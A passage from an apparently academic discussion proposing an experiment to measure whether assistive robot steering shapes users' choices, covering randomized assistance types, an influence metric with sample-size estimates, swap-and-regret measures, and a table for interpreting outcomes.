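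Asking people to rate the items may affect what they later choose, even if they do so early. Newman and colleagues avoided asking people what they wanted for this reason, so they had to rely on gaze. Having people rate a long list of items a week before they choose should weaken the effect. Researchers could also skip the ratings for a randomly chosen quarter of participants to check whether rating the items changes how people respond to the robot.

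The type of help would vary at random among no help, direct help, legible help and a move meant to make the next input more informative. A separate coin toss would decide which object the robot favored at first. After its first movement, the robot would respond to the joystick as usual. The coin toss matters because, in normal use, a robot favors the object it thinks the user wants, and people would often end up with that object even if the robot had no influence on them.

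The effect on choices would then be

influence = P(user takes the right object | robot first favors right) − P(user takes the right object | robot first favors left)

In the earlier example with evenly spread preferences, 57% of users took the right-hand object after direct help toward it. By symmetry, 43% would take it after direct help toward the left-hand one, so the influence is 14 percentage points. For exaggerated motion, the figures are 71% and 29%, a difference of 42 points. If each person makes one choice, an 80% chance of detecting the larger effect requires about 20 people for each direction. Detecting the smaller effect requires about 200 for each direction, far more than any study of assisted steering described here has had.

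Unassisted steering isn't a neutral baseline, so participants should make some choices by naming an item, which an experimenter then hands to them. How often those choices differ from the ratings shows how much people's tastes change without any steering.

To measure regret, an experimenter could offer participants a free swap at the end and give the other item to those who accept. A week later, the experimenter could ask which item they would take if they could choose again. The swap offer should come before any questions about reasons, since explaining a choice encourages people to justify it. Some people will swap even when the robot hasn't influenced their choice, so the swap rate should be compared with the rate for items participants chose by name.

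| Final choices | Swaps and later regret | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| The favored object makes no difference, and departures from the ratings are no more common than when people name an item | No higher | The help elicited goals without shaping them |
| More people take the favored object | Higher | The help shaped choices in a way that people didn't want |
| More people take the favored object | No higher | The help shaped choices, but people accept the result |
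| No average difference, but more departures from the ratings | Either | Some people followed the robot and others avoided its suggestion |
| Departures are more common without help than with it | Lower with help | The help let people reach things that were otherwise too much work |

The first result would be convincing only if the study was large enough to rule out effects that matter. The third is the hardest to interpret, because people may have been nearly indifferent, decided that the saved effort was worth it, or talked themselves into liking what they got. If the only people who switched had rated their options almost equally, there would be little to worry about. If people also gave up items they had rated much higher, their lack of regret would be weak reassurance.

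A robot's help can also affect what people choose by making it hard for them to change their minds. *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025) warns that relying too much on the assistive controller can suppress genuine changes in the user's intent. An experimenter could test for this by giving people a reason to reconsider in some trials, such as by mentioning halfway through that the drink is warm. If fewer people then switched with help than without it, the robot would be keeping them on a goal they no longer had.
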